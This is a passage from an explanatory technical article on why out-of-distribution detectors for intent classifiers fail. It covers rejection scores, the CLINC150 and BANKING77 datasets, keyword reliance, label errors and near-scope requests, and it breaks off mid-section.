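# Why out-of-distribution detectors for intent classifiers fail: keywords, misspellings and rejection thresholds

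## How an intent classifier accepts or rejects a request

A task-oriented dialogue system is software that does a limited set of jobs through conversation, such as moving money between accounts or reporting a lost card. Each job is called an intent, and each message from a user is an utterance. An intent classifier assigns utterances to intents. Users seldom know exactly which jobs the system can do, so some of their requests fit no intent, and the system should reject these with a fallback reply instead of acting on them. Researchers call these unsupported requests out-of-distribution (OOD), out-of-domain or out-of-scope, and all three terms mean that the request belongs to none of the intents in the classifier's training data.

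In a false acceptance, the system treats an unsupported request as supported and does or says something irrelevant. In a false rejection, it turns away a request it could have handled. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, consider false acceptance worse because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a fallback reply at least invites the user to try again. That ranking is reasonable for a single exchange, but less so when the system rejects a customer's report of a stolen card three times in a row.

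### From words to an intent

Take the utterance "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are mostly whole words for common vocabulary and fragments for rare words. An encoder, a neural network with prior training on large amounts of text, computes a vector for each token: a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base) that reflects the token and its neighbours. A pooling step merges the token vectors into one vector for the whole utterance. A final layer turns that vector into one number per intent, the logit $z_k$, and the intent with the highest logit wins. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

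$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Most measurements of rejection use encoders the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its close relative RoBERTa, but the same arrangement is also used with newer models. *The Hidden States Cookbook* (Bogachov, Letov and Zhao, 2026) compares pooling methods with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, as the encoder. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, while attention pooling learns which tokens to weight more heavily. On banking queries padded with synthetic greetings, politeness and off-topic remarks, attention pooling reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 90.3, against 86.4 for mean pooling. On clean queries, taking the vector of the last token did as well as attention pooling or slightly better. The pooling method therefore affects how much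 each word counts before any decision about rejection. Systems that prompt a large language model to name the intent, or to answer "none", skip most of these steps.

### Four scores

The classifier as described so far always returns an intent, even for nonsense. To reject an utterance $x$, the system needs a score $S(x)$ that measures how closely $x$ resembles supported requests, and a threshold $\delta$. It accepts the utterance if $S(x) \ge \delta$ and rejects it otherwise. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2022) call this pattern "extract and score" and describe it as the prevailing one in the field.

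The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the winning intent:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score, the top softmax probability, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and acknowledged its weakness. The probabilities must add up to 1 across the supported intents, with nothing set aside for "none of these", and the exponential function magnifies small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. They argued that the score can be useful without being believable as a probability, as long as unsupported inputs tend to score lower than supported ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*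 (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

The sum depends mostly on the largest logits, so the score is high when at least one intent matches strongly. The score also reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Adding 3 to every logit raises the energy score by 3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. An utterance that matches every intent weakly can therefore have the same top probability as one that matches them all strongly, but a different energy score.

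The other two scores ignore the logits and measure where the utterance's vector $f(x)$ lies. The Mahalanobis score, in the form that Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021) give in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average vector of the training examples of intent $c$ and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely the examples spread in each direction. The expression is the squared distance to the nearest intent's average, with a minus sign, so the best possible score is 0. The covariance adjusts the ruler. If the training vectors have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, independent one, a step of length 1 costs 0.25 along the first and 4 along the second.

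Cosine similarity compares the utterance with single examples instead of averages:

$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_i \, \frac{f(x)\cdot f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x_i)\rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ runs over the training examples, and the score is 1 when the utterance's vector points in the same direction as that of one of them. One close neighbour is enough for a high score, even if that neighbour is unusual for its intent.

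In all four formulas, a higher score means the request is more like the supported ones. Many papers use the reverse. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, define the same four scores so that a higher score means the request is more likely to be unsupported. They also compute cosine similarity to examples in the validation set, the data held back for tuning, rather than the training set.

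### Choosing and rejecting are separate steps

Suppose a bank's assistant knows three intents (transfer, balance and lost card) and rejects any utterance whose maximum softmax probability is below 0.70. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Utterance | Logits: transfer, balance, lost card | Top probability | Energy score | Chosen intent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking | 5.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.94 | 5.07 | transfer | accept |
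| shift a hundred bucks over to checking | 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 | 0.59 | 2.53 | transfer | reject |
| transfer my mortgage to my new house | 4.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.91 | 4.09 | transfer | accept |

The classifier assigns the second utterance the right intent, but the system rejects it. A test that checked only the chosen intent would count this as a success. The third utterance is a request for a service that this assistant does not offer, but the system accepts it. No threshold fixes both errors, because the unsupported request scores higher than the supported one. The system accepts both at a threshold of 0.55 and rejects both at 0.92. The energy score ranks the three utterances in the same order, so switching to it would not help here.

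Choosing an intent and deciding whether to accept the request are separate steps, even when both use the same comparison. The system of Cho and colleagues finds the training example most similar to the request, takes the intent from its label, and uses the similarity as the score. It can therefore choose the correct intent but still reject the request because the similarity is below the threshold.

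### Measuring the errors

The literature mostly uses two measures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random supported request scores higher than a random unsupported one. It needs no threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The table contains two pairs of a supported and an unsupported request, and the supported request scores higher in only one of them, so the AUROC is 50%. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of unsupported requests the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of supported ones.

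AUROC and FPR@95 can give quite different impressions of the same improvement. Shen and colleagues tested a BERT classifier on CLINC150, a standard dataset for this task. Switching from the maximum softmax probability to the Mahalanobis score raised AUROC only from 95.0% to 96.9%, but cut the share of unsupported requests accepted (FPR@95) from 22.0% to 12.7%. Neither measure shows how well a threshold fixed in advance will work on new requests.

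Papers differ on which requests they call positive. Shen and colleagues and Cho and colleagues treat supported requests as positive, so a false positive is a false acceptance. Larson and colleagues report recall on out-of-scope queries, the share of unsupported requests that the system catches. This treats unsupported requests as positive, so a false positive would be a false rejection. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same when both the positive class and the sign of the score are reversed. FPR@95 and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, can change. With unsupported requests as positive, FPR@95 would be the share of supported requests rejected once the system catches 95% of unsupported ones. For the BERT classifier with maximum softmax probability, Shen and colleagues report an AUPR of 98.5% with supported requests as positive and 84.6% with unsupported ones.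 The first figure is higher largely because CLINC150's test set has 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 unsupported ones, so a detector that guessed at random would already get about 82% with supported requests as positive and about 18% with unsupported ones.

### CLINC150 and three ways to reject

Larson and colleagues, at the dialogue company Clinc, built CLINC150 because earlier intent datasets had no unsupported requests to test on. It has 150 intents in 10 domains, including banking, travel, kitchen and small talk. Each intent has 100 queries for training (15,000 in all), 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 queries are out of scope, with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

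Crowd workers wrote the sentences for 20 cents a task. Some tasks asked for questions and commands on a topic, phrased as the worker would say them to an artificial assistant, and the researchers sorted the answers into intents by hand. To get more examples of each intent, they then had workers rephrase sentences or respond to a described scenario. Some of the out-of-scope queries were workers' mistakes, sentences written for one of the supported intents that matched none of them. Others came from new prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, though only about 69% of the queries from those prompts were out of scope. The researchers lowercased the text, removed the final punctuation and kept each worker's supported queries within a single split, so that one person's habits of phrasing would not appear in both training and test data.

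Researchers disagree about how hard the out-of-scope queries are. Larson and colleagues describe them as similar in style to supported queries and often similar in topic. Cho and colleagues class them as far from the training data, based on a later manual check by other researchers. Examples such as "how are my sports teams doing" suggest that at least some are easy.

The CLINC150 paper compares three basic ways to reject out-of-scope queries. The first adds a 151st class to the classifier and trains it on out-of-scope examples. The second rejects a query when the classifier's probability falls below a threshold. It needs no out-of-scope examples for training, though the researchers used some to choose the threshold. The third uses a separate binary classifier to decide whether a query is in scope before it reaches the intent classifier. Because in-scope queries far outnumber out-of-scope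 ones, the researchers trained this binary classifier either with the in-scope set cut to 1,000 queries or with Wikipedia sentences added to the out-of-scope set.

| Way to reject | Out-of-scope training data | Accuracy on supported queries | Unsupported queries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 queries | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 queries | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
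| Binary classifier, reduced in-scope set | 250 queries | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Binary classifier, Wikipedia added | 250 queries and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The extra class worked much better with more out-of-scope examples, but they are expensive to collect and can never cover everything users might ask. Adding thousands of Wikipedia sentences did not solve this problem, and BERT caught fewer unsupported queries with them than with the reduced set. The best classifier in the study, the Rasa toolkit with an extra class and 250 out-of-scope examples, caught 66% of unsupported queries.

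The error rate also depends on where the threshold is set. In the threshold row, BERT accepted 48% of unsupported queries. Shen and colleagues later found that a BERT classifier with the same kind of score accepted only 22% when the threshold had to let 95% of supported queries through. The training runs differed, but the threshold probably explains a good part of the gap. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best overall result on a validation set with thirty times as many supported queries as unsupported ones, which favours accepting requests.

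### BANKING77

The other standard dataset, BANKING77, covers a single subject in much finer detail. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released it with *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. It contains 13,083 customer service queries in 77 banking intents. The queries average 12 words, compared with 8 in CLINC150, and some intents partly overlap. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" belongs to the intent for lost cards, while "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belongs to the intent for linking an existing card. Both queries contain "lost card", and Casanueva and colleagues note that single words do not always identify the intent.

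Casanueva and colleagues at the London company PolyAI do not explain who wrote the dataset's queries or under what instructions. The dataset's card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, lists the annotators as "N/A" and has no discussion of biases. It is therefore hard to judge how closely the queries resemble what a real bank's customers would type.

The labels in BANKING77 are also uncertain. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, ran two automatic checks on the 10,003 training queries. One searched for labels that conflicted with a classifier's predictions, the other for pairs of nearly identical sentences with different labels. Together they flagged over 1,400 queries, about 14%. One of these, "Can you tell me the status of my new card?", has the label for lost or stolen cards. Removing the flagged queries raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to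 92.4%, but part of that gain may reflect an easier test, since confusing queries were also removed from the evaluation.

Wrong labels can distort tests of rejection because BANKING77 has no unsupported queries of its own. Researchers usually create them by leaving some of the 77 intents out of training and treating their queries as unsupported. Suppose the classifier was trained on queries about new cards, but one such query is mislabeled with an intent that was left out. If the classifier correctly accepts that query, the test counts a false acceptance.

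## How reliance on keywords causes errors in both directions

CLINC150 has an intent called "text", for requests to send a text message. Cho and colleagues found the word "text" in 96 of its 100 training sentences. Suppose three sentences from the other 149 intents also contain it. A rule that assigned every sentence containing "text" to this intent would then be right 96 times out of 99 (97% precision) and would miss only four of the intent's sentences. A classifier can do this well using only that word, without any information on whether the user wants to send a message, read one or make the letters on the screen larger.

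A keyword is a word that occurs in most training examples of one intent and rarely in those of others. Keyword reliance means that a classifier bases its decisions on a few keywords and gives the rest of the sentence little weight. It leads to false acceptances because unsupported requests can contain a keyword, and to false rejections because supported requests may not contain one.

### Why training rewards keywords

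Keywords also recur in intents other than "text". The preview of *clinc_oos*, Hugging Face's hosted copy of CLINC150, begins with eight requests about direct deposit, and seven of them contain the words "direct deposit". The other asks how to get paychecks "put directly" into a savings account.

The way the sentences were collected is probably part of the reason. A crowd worker who has to rephrase a sentence, or to ask for something in a described situation, will usually use the obvious noun. Larson and colleagues collected 100 training queries per intent because a team with a limited budget could gather about that many, and a sample of that size will contain few rare phrasings. Keeping each worker's queries within one split doesn't stop words that nearly every worker uses from appearing in both the training and test data. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, Zhang, Singh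 and colleagues (2024) compared the wording of training and test queries in CLINC150, BANKING77 and HWU64, a third intent dataset. The original test queries shared more vocabulary with the training data than either of two sets of newly generated queries did. The researchers suggest this is probably because people wrote the originals in one style with little variety.

In the CLINC150 paper, Larson and colleagues tested BERT alongside a support vector machine, an older linear classifier, which was given the words in each query but not their order. With an extra class for unsupported requests, the support vector machine chose the right intent for 91.0% of supported queries, against BERT's 96.9%, but it caught only 14.5% of unsupported queries, against BERT's 40.3%. On this dataset, knowing which words occur is nearly enough to choose an intent but far from enough to reject an unsupported request.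 The comparison shows that BERT could get most of its accuracy on supported queries from the words alone, without using their order, though it does not prove that BERT works this way.

The mathematics of training also favours the keyword. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct intent of the sentence $x$. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct intent's logit is

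$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p(y \mid x) - 1$$

At the start of training, the classifier treats all 150 intents as equally likely, so $p$ is 1/150 and each sentence pushes the correct logit up by an amount proportional to 0.99. Once $p$ reaches 0.95, that factor is only 0.05. In a linear classifier on word counts, a word's weight receives the sum of the pushes from all the intent's sentences that contain it. The weight of "text" receives 96 pushes in every pass through the data, while the weight of a word such as "mom" receives perhaps ten. The weight of "text" therefore grows fastest, which raises $p$ and shrinks the later pushes, so the weights of the other words change little. BERT is more complicated because each token's vector also depends on its neighbours, but its final layer usually trains on the same loss, and the pushes shrink in the same way.

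A keyword is still useful evidence, since someone who types "text" to an assistant often does want to send one. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) treats keyword reliance as a case of shortcut learning, in which a model learns an easy solution that does not generalise. The paper acknowledges that a shortcut can help accuracy on familiar data. In its example, a classifier sorts texts by topic, and one topic is the company Apple. If most training texts on the company contain its name, the classifier may assign "I ate an apple this morning" to that topic, and may miss a sentence about Tim Cook that does not mention the company.

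### A worked example

Take an invented classifier with 150 intents. For the intent "text", the keyword adds 8 to the logit and the usual context, such as a recipient and something to pass on, adds 2. All 149 rival logits stay at 0, so each rival contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax sum, and the probability of "text" at logit $z$ is

$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + 149}$$

The system rejects any request whose top probability is below 0.70.

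| Request | Supported? | Logit of "text" | Top probability | Energy score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| send a text to my sister that I'm late | yes | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0.99 | 10.01 | accept |
| how large is the text on this page | no | 8 | 0.95 | 8.05 | accept |
| tell my sister that I'm late | yes | 2 | 0.05 | 5.05 | reject |

The question about the page is a false acceptance, and "Tell my sister that I'm late" is a false rejection. In the second case, the classifier still ranks the right intent first, because the context alone gives it a logit of 2, compared with 0 for the others. But with 149 rivals, an intent needs a logit of about 5.85 to reach a probability of 0.70.

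As in the earlier banking example, neither a different threshold nor the energy score fixes both errors. A request that matches no intent, with every logit at 0, has an energy of 5.01, so "tell my sister that I'm late" gets almost the same score as gibberish.

Cosine similarity has the same problem. In a representation with one axis for the keyword and another for the context, a typical training sentence might lie at (8, 2). A request with only the keyword would lie at (8, 0) and have a similarity of 0.97 to that sentence, while a request with only the context would lie at (0, 2) and have a similarity of 0.24. Any score computed from a representation in which the keyword dominates will mostly measure the keyword.

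Better weights exist, but training on the ordinary sentences does not favor them. Suppose the keyword were worth 2 and the context 8. A sentence with both would still have a logit of 10, a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.007. The two difficult requests would swap probabilities, with 0.95 for "tell my sister that I'm late" and 0.05 for the question about the page, and the system would decide both correctly. If the keyword and the context were worth 5 each, both requests would get 0.50 and the system would reject both, which removes the false acceptance but leaves the false rejection. In this example a threshold can separate the two requests only if the context counts for more than the keyword, and the 96 sentences that contain both do not determine which counts for more.

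The four training sentences without "text" do push the classifier to rely less on that word. When the context adds 2 to the score, each of them has a loss of 3.05, about 450 times the loss of a sentence with both "text" and the context. But the classifier can reduce that loss by learning more keywords, such as "message" or "let her know", which doesn't help it recognize a supported request that contains none of them.

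Training does even less to correct false acceptances. A classifier that rejects by threshold is trained only on supported requests, so no example shows it that "text" can also occur in a request it should reject. Adding a class for unsupported requests helps only with the keywords that its training examples happen to contain. The standard version of CLINC150 has 100 such examples for 150 intents, fewer than one per intent.

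The example, which adds a fixed amount for each word, is simpler than any real encoder. BERT gives "text" a different vector after "send a" than after "large is the". How much the context matters in practice has to be measured.

### What one BERT classifier got wrong

Cho and colleagues looked at individual errors of their own system, LaCL. It trains BERT-base to place sentences of the same intent close together and sentences of different intents far apart, and it combines information from all of BERT's layers into one vector. For this analysis, they trained and tested LaCL on CLINC150. They scored each request by its cosine similarity to the nearest training example and set the threshold to accept 95% of supported requests.

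LaCL was the best system in their comparison. At that threshold, it accepted an average of 6.7% of CLINC150's unsupported queries, compared with 12.1% for a BERT classifier with ordinary training and the same scoring method. LaCL's training also masks random stretches of each sentence, which should discourage dependence on any one word. The remaining errors are therefore those of a system that was fairly strong for a model of its size in 2022.

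The researchers published 12 false acceptances and 15 false rejections. They attributed seven of the false acceptances to keywords and five of the false rejections to missing keywords. The table shows four of each.

| Request | Correct intent | Nearest intent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can i find cheap rental skis nearby | none | car rental | accept |
| What oil is best for chicken | none | how to change a car's oil | accept |
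| Check battery health on this device | none | jump-starting a car | accept |
| Read text | none | text | accept |
| Did i stick to my dinner budget | spending history | spending history | reject |
| That's all i need, i'm going now | goodbye | goodbye | reject |
| Tell fred that i don't have his guitar | text | find my phone | reject |
| I want to tell susan that the meeting has been cancelled | text | cancel a reservation | reject |

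The request for rental skis is the clearest case. "Rental" fits the car rental intent, but "skis" rules it out, and the system still accepted the request. The requests about oil for chicken and the battery of a device are similar. Each contains one word associated with cars, but the rest of the sentence shows that the request is about something else.

The intent "text" produced errors in both directions. The system wrongly accepted "Read text", which contains little besides the keyword. It wrongly rejected the messages for Fred and Susan, which are ordinary requests to send a text but don't contain the word "text". Susan's message also contains "cancelled", which is close to another intent's keyword and probably explains why the message's nearest neighbour was a request to cancel a reservation.

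The system ranked the right intent first for three of the five requests in the missing-keyword group but still rejected them, as in the worked example. It ranked a wrong intent first for the messages for Fred and Susan, so a lower threshold would have turned those two rejections into wrong actions. The other ten printed false rejections involve misspellings and nonstandard or uncommon words.

These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because Cho and colleagues chose them and did not report how many errors of each kind the system made. They printed 12 of about 67 false acceptances (6.7% of 1,000 unsupported test queries) and 15 of about 225 false rejections (5% of 4,500 supported queries, with the threshold set to accept 95%). Keyword reliance can affect which supported queries are rejected but not how many, because the threshold fixes the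 total at about 5%, so that total is not evidence about keywords.

The researchers also did not test their explanation by changing the words. They bolded the words they held responsible for the errors, and some of these readings are debatable. They bolded no word in "Who invented the internet", which the system mistook for a question about who made the assistant. The similarity may be in the whole phrase, since inventing and making are close in meaning. "Do i overspend when it comes to fast food" is in the missing-keyword group, although "overspend" contains "spend". All the examples come from one model and one dataset. The masking experiments on near-scope requests (unsupported requests on the same subject as the supported ones) come closer to a causal test.

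### Mistakes in the test labels

Cho and colleagues list the other five of the 12 printed false acceptances as mislabelled. The test set marks these queries as unsupported although CLINC150 has an intent for each, so the system was right to accept them. One is "Give me the weather forecast for today", and the dataset has a weather intent. The other four ask for the current electric bill, a fact about the band Linkin Park, a new pair of eyeglasses, and stamps and envelopes. The system assigned these four to the intents for bills, fun facts and orders.

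Five of the 12 selected false acceptances are labelling mistakes, but that proportion can't be extended to all false acceptances on CLINC150, because the 12 are a selection and Cho and colleagues describe the mislabelled cases as few. Even so, five queries out of 1,000 make up half a percentage point of a false acceptance rate of 6.7%. As systems improve, the fixed number of wrong labels accounts for a growing share of the remaining errors.

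Larson and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, describing the labeling of unsupported queries as painstaking work that requires expert knowledge. An annotator has to know all 150 intents and rule out every one. The queries that began as workers' failed attempts at a supported intent are presumably among the hardest to judge.

Löwe and Silcock (2026) checked the labels more recently in *Agentic Clustering*, which tests a way to sort texts into categories with language models. A model read a description of each category and assigned each of CLINC150's 5,500 test queries to a category or to "out of scope". It put 891 of the 1,000 unsupported queries out of scope, along with 96 of the 4,500 supported ones. Löwe and Silcock reviewed the disagreements and found that the dataset's label was wrong in some of them, again including the request for today's weather forecast. They also found mistakes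 in the other direction. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labelled as requests to change a PIN, and three queries about a lost school report card, such as "my report card was lost help!", are labelled as reports of a lost bank card.

The request about school report cards contains the words "report", "lost" and "card" but has nothing to do with a bank. Its label follows the keywords, so a classifier that matches words and accepts the request is scored as correct, while one that takes the school into account and rejects it is scored as making a false rejection. The weather forecast has the opposite problem, because accepting it counts as an error even though the system can handle the request.

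Löwe and Silcock name nine wrong labels and do not estimate a total. Nine among 5,500 queries would hardly change measured accuracy. They have more effect on an error analysis, which covers only the queries where the classifier and the label disagree, because wrong labels are concentrated there. Readers should check every printed "error" against the list of intents before taking it as a sign of keyword reliance.

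### Keywords in unsupported requests

A classifier that depends heavily on keywords can still make few false acceptances if unsupported requests seldom contain those keywords. Moon and colleagues counted how often the keywords of one class appeared in texts from another, using Amazon reviews in 50 product classes rather than requests to an assistant. To find the keywords, they trained a classifier and picked the words with the highest attention weights, which are the classifier's internal weighting of the words in a text.

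Keywords mostly appeared in only one of the classes the classifier was trained on, which makes them convenient shortcuts. They overlapped more between known and unknown classes. For instance, reviews in the class "Autos" shared keywords with reviews in the class "Iron". A classifier can therefore learn to treat a word as identifying a class when the word only distinguishes that class from the others in the training data.

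Moon and colleagues also compared positive and negative reviews of films and food, so the classes stayed the same while the subject changed. Keywords for the same sentiment only partly overlapped, and negative film reviews shared some keywords with positive food reviews. A classifier trained on one subject would therefore lack some of the keywords for the other and associate a few with the wrong sentiment. Similarly, a supported request may lack the keywords that an intent classifier learned.

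The counts show opportunities for error, not actual errors. They also may not carry over directly from reviews to intents. A review has many words, so a single misleading one has less influence. Under mean pooling, one word makes up about an eighth of the vector for an average CLINC150 query, and the keyword in "Read text" makes up half. If anything, short requests should be more exposed to misleading keywords.

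Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, report that intent classifiers fail to detect unsupported requests more often when the requests are designed to be hard than when they are general. Reliance on keywords could explain this result, but a classifier that uses the whole sentence could also produce it if it can't reliably distinguish similar requests.

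### Negated and implied requests

Zhang and colleagues tested for errors in both directions in one experiment. They compared requests from the test sets of BANKING77, HWU64 and CLINC150 with two kinds of generated request. A negated request keeps most of an original request's words but reverses its meaning, so "I want to order a pizza" becomes "I don't want to order pizza". An implied request is written from the intent and an imagined situation rather than from an original, and it hints at the purpose without stating it, as in "I am really hungry". Models behind ChatGPT wrote both kinds, which were checked automatically and by people.

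The experiment measures distances between vectors. If $u$ is the original request, $u^{p}$ the implied one and $u^{n}$ the negated one, an encoder passes when

$$D(f(u), f(u^{p})) < D(f(u), f(u^{n}))$$

where $D$ is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity. In plain terms, the original should lie closer to a request with the same purpose than to its own denial.

Zhang and colleagues tested four encoders: a standard sentence encoder, one trained specifically on intents, and two sizes of Instructor, an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the text. The encoders passed only 2.0% to 3.9% of the triplets. In the rest, a negated request such as "I don't want to order pizza" lay closer to the original request than an indirect one such as "I am really hungry" did. When a direct request such as "I need pizza" replaced the indirect one, the pass rate was still only 19% to 24%.

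This test is severe because the negated sentence is an edit of the request it is compared with, so the two share most of their words. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the implied request lies closer to the original than to the negation. The encoders passed this version for 67% to 71% of triplets, where guessing would give 50%. They represent some of the purpose behind an indirect request, but shared wording easily outweighs it.

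The distances also affect which intent a classifier chooses. Zhang and colleagues built a simple classifier that, for each intent, averages the vectors of its name and ten examples, then assigns each request to the intent with the nearest average. It was right on 83% to 86% of the original requests and 28% to 34% of the implied ones.

| Encoder | Original requests | Implied requests |
|---|---|---|
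| Standard sentence encoder | 83.3% | 28.2% |
| Encoder trained on intents | 84.7% | 30.1% |
| Instructor, base | 85.8% | 30.9% |
| Instructor, large | 86.2% | 34.3% |

Some of this drop comes from the test itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an implied request can fit several intents. Someone who is hungry may want to order food, find a restaurant or look up a recipe, but the test accepts only one answer. Some of the generated sentences are also flawed. When people judged a sample, 52 of 59 implied requests conveyed the intent, and 9 of 59 negated ones still conveyed the intent they were supposed to negate.

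The encoders' vectors also appear to contain information about negation. In another test, Zhang and colleagues measured whether each negated request was closer to the intent or to its negation. The encoders placed 78% to 87% of these requests closer to the negation. The information about negation has little influence on which intent is nearest, however, because an intent classifier has no class called "does not want to order food".

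The experiment did not include a rejection threshold, but a threshold on the cosine score would tend to accept negated requests, which lie close to supported examples, and reject implied ones, which lie further away. The two errors can follow one another. According to Zhang and colleagues, users often negate an intent after a system has sent them to the wrong place. A customer whose question about skis ended in a car rental menu might type "no, I don't want to rent a car", which contains more car rental vocabulary than the original question.

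### When the test data share the wording

The encoders in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were about 85% accurate on the original test sets, and their weakness appeared only when the wording changed. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same effect in an assistant for a course on database design. One of the assistant's intent detectors uses only wording patterns, such as an imperative verb with an explicit signal word. The paper compares this detector with language models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash.

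On a synthetic set of requests, the pattern detector had the highest average F1 score, 65.6, though its lead over Gemini's 60.2 was not statistically significant. On real requests, it scored 62.5 and Gemini scored 80.6. The pattern detector found no intent in 133 real requests but only 9 synthetic ones, although the real set was only about a third larger. Most of its errors on the real set came from requests for an explanation, which made up 44% of the queries. It was right every time it reported such a request, but it found only the 9% that were in the prototypical form.

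The detector was a set of hand-written patterns rather than a neural classifier, and the corpora were small, with 143 intents to detect in the synthetic set and 196 in the real one. It still illustrates the extreme case, in which a detector that depends entirely on wording has perfect precision but very low recall when users phrase things in their own way. Results on the synthetic set gave little warning of this. CLINC150's training and test queries come from the same collection tasks, so a classifier could score high accuracy on the test set and still depend on wording to a lesser degree.

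### From correlation to use

A keyword can be strongly associated with an intent in the data and still have little effect on a particular classifier. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) makes this distinction for other kinds of text classifier. One of its tasks is natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard dataset for this task, the odds of the label "contradiction" are almost three times as high with the word "never" as without it (an odds ratio of 2.86). Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this does not establish whether a model trained on the data relies on the word.

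To test whether a classifier uses a suspected cue, the researchers have a language model edit an example to remove the cue but keep the meaning. A short program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The researchers then compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. They conclude that the classifier uses the cue only if the average fall in probability is larger than a set margin and statistically significant.

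BERT used nine of ten cues in the inference data, and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa was not affected by cues for contradiction that influenced BERT, although both had trained on the same examples. On sentiment data, the method found no cue that the models used, despite the correlations. So training data alone do not determine how much a model relies on keywords, and the errors that Cho and colleagues found with BERT need not appear to the same degree in another encoder.

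Intents are a more extreme case than any of these. With 96 occurrences inside the "text" intent and an assumed three outside it, the odds ratio for "text" is about 119,000, so a classifier very likely uses the word. But the method would need changes to work on intents. It has an optional filter that discards any cue found in too large a share of a label's examples, because such a cue is considered part of the label's definition. That filter could well remove a word found in 96% of an intent's sentences. The word "text" is close to being part of the definition of sending a text, but a classifier is wrong to treat it as sufficient or necessary.

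Some of the association may still be an accident of one dataset. *idSCD* (2026) builds on the idea that classifiers can learn links between keywords and classes that hold in one dataset but are not causal for the task. It records the strength of every such link in a trained model and uses the resulting table as a fingerprint to infer whether a given dataset was part of the training data. If intent classifiers also learn such links, part of what they learn about "text" reflects how CLINC150's crowd workers phrased their answers and would not hold for the customers of a real service.

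Neither *UNMASK* nor *idSCD* measures keyword reliance in an intent classifier. A direct test would need to replace "text" with "message" in supported requests, to count how many the system rejects because the word is missing, and add "text" to unsupported requests, to count how many it accepts because of the word. Both counts would have to come from the same model at the same threshold, since changing the threshold can always lower one while raising the other.

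## Requests close to the supported ones, and what masking keywords shows

A bank's assistant may be able to tell customers how much they owe on a bill but not when the bill is due. Questions about due dates are then near-scope requests, and they use much the same words as the supported ones. If keyword reliance causes false acceptances, near-scope requests should produce many of them. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, measured how well classifiers reject such requests, then hid the shared words to see whether the errors went away. (This is a different team from the one that tested negated and implied requests.)

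### Holding out similar intents

CLINC150's unsupported queries are a poor test of this. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of them and found only four related to banking and none to credit cards. Larson and colleagues may still be right that the queries are often similar in topic to supported ones, since Zhang and colleagues reported on only two of the dataset's ten domains.

The researchers therefore made near-scope requests out of supported ones. They removed five of the 15 intents in CLINC150's banking domain, choosing ones that resembled some of the others, and treated their queries as unsupported. The classifier was trained on requests for a bill's balance, for example, but not on requests for its due date, and on "account blocked" but not "freeze account". They did the same with the credit card domain, keeping "credit score" and removing "improve credit score". In BANKING77 they held out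 27 of the 77 intents at random, so that split is less deliberately confusing, although every intent in it concerns banking.

This method is cheap, because the existing labels settle which requests are unsupported, but any wrong labels carry over.

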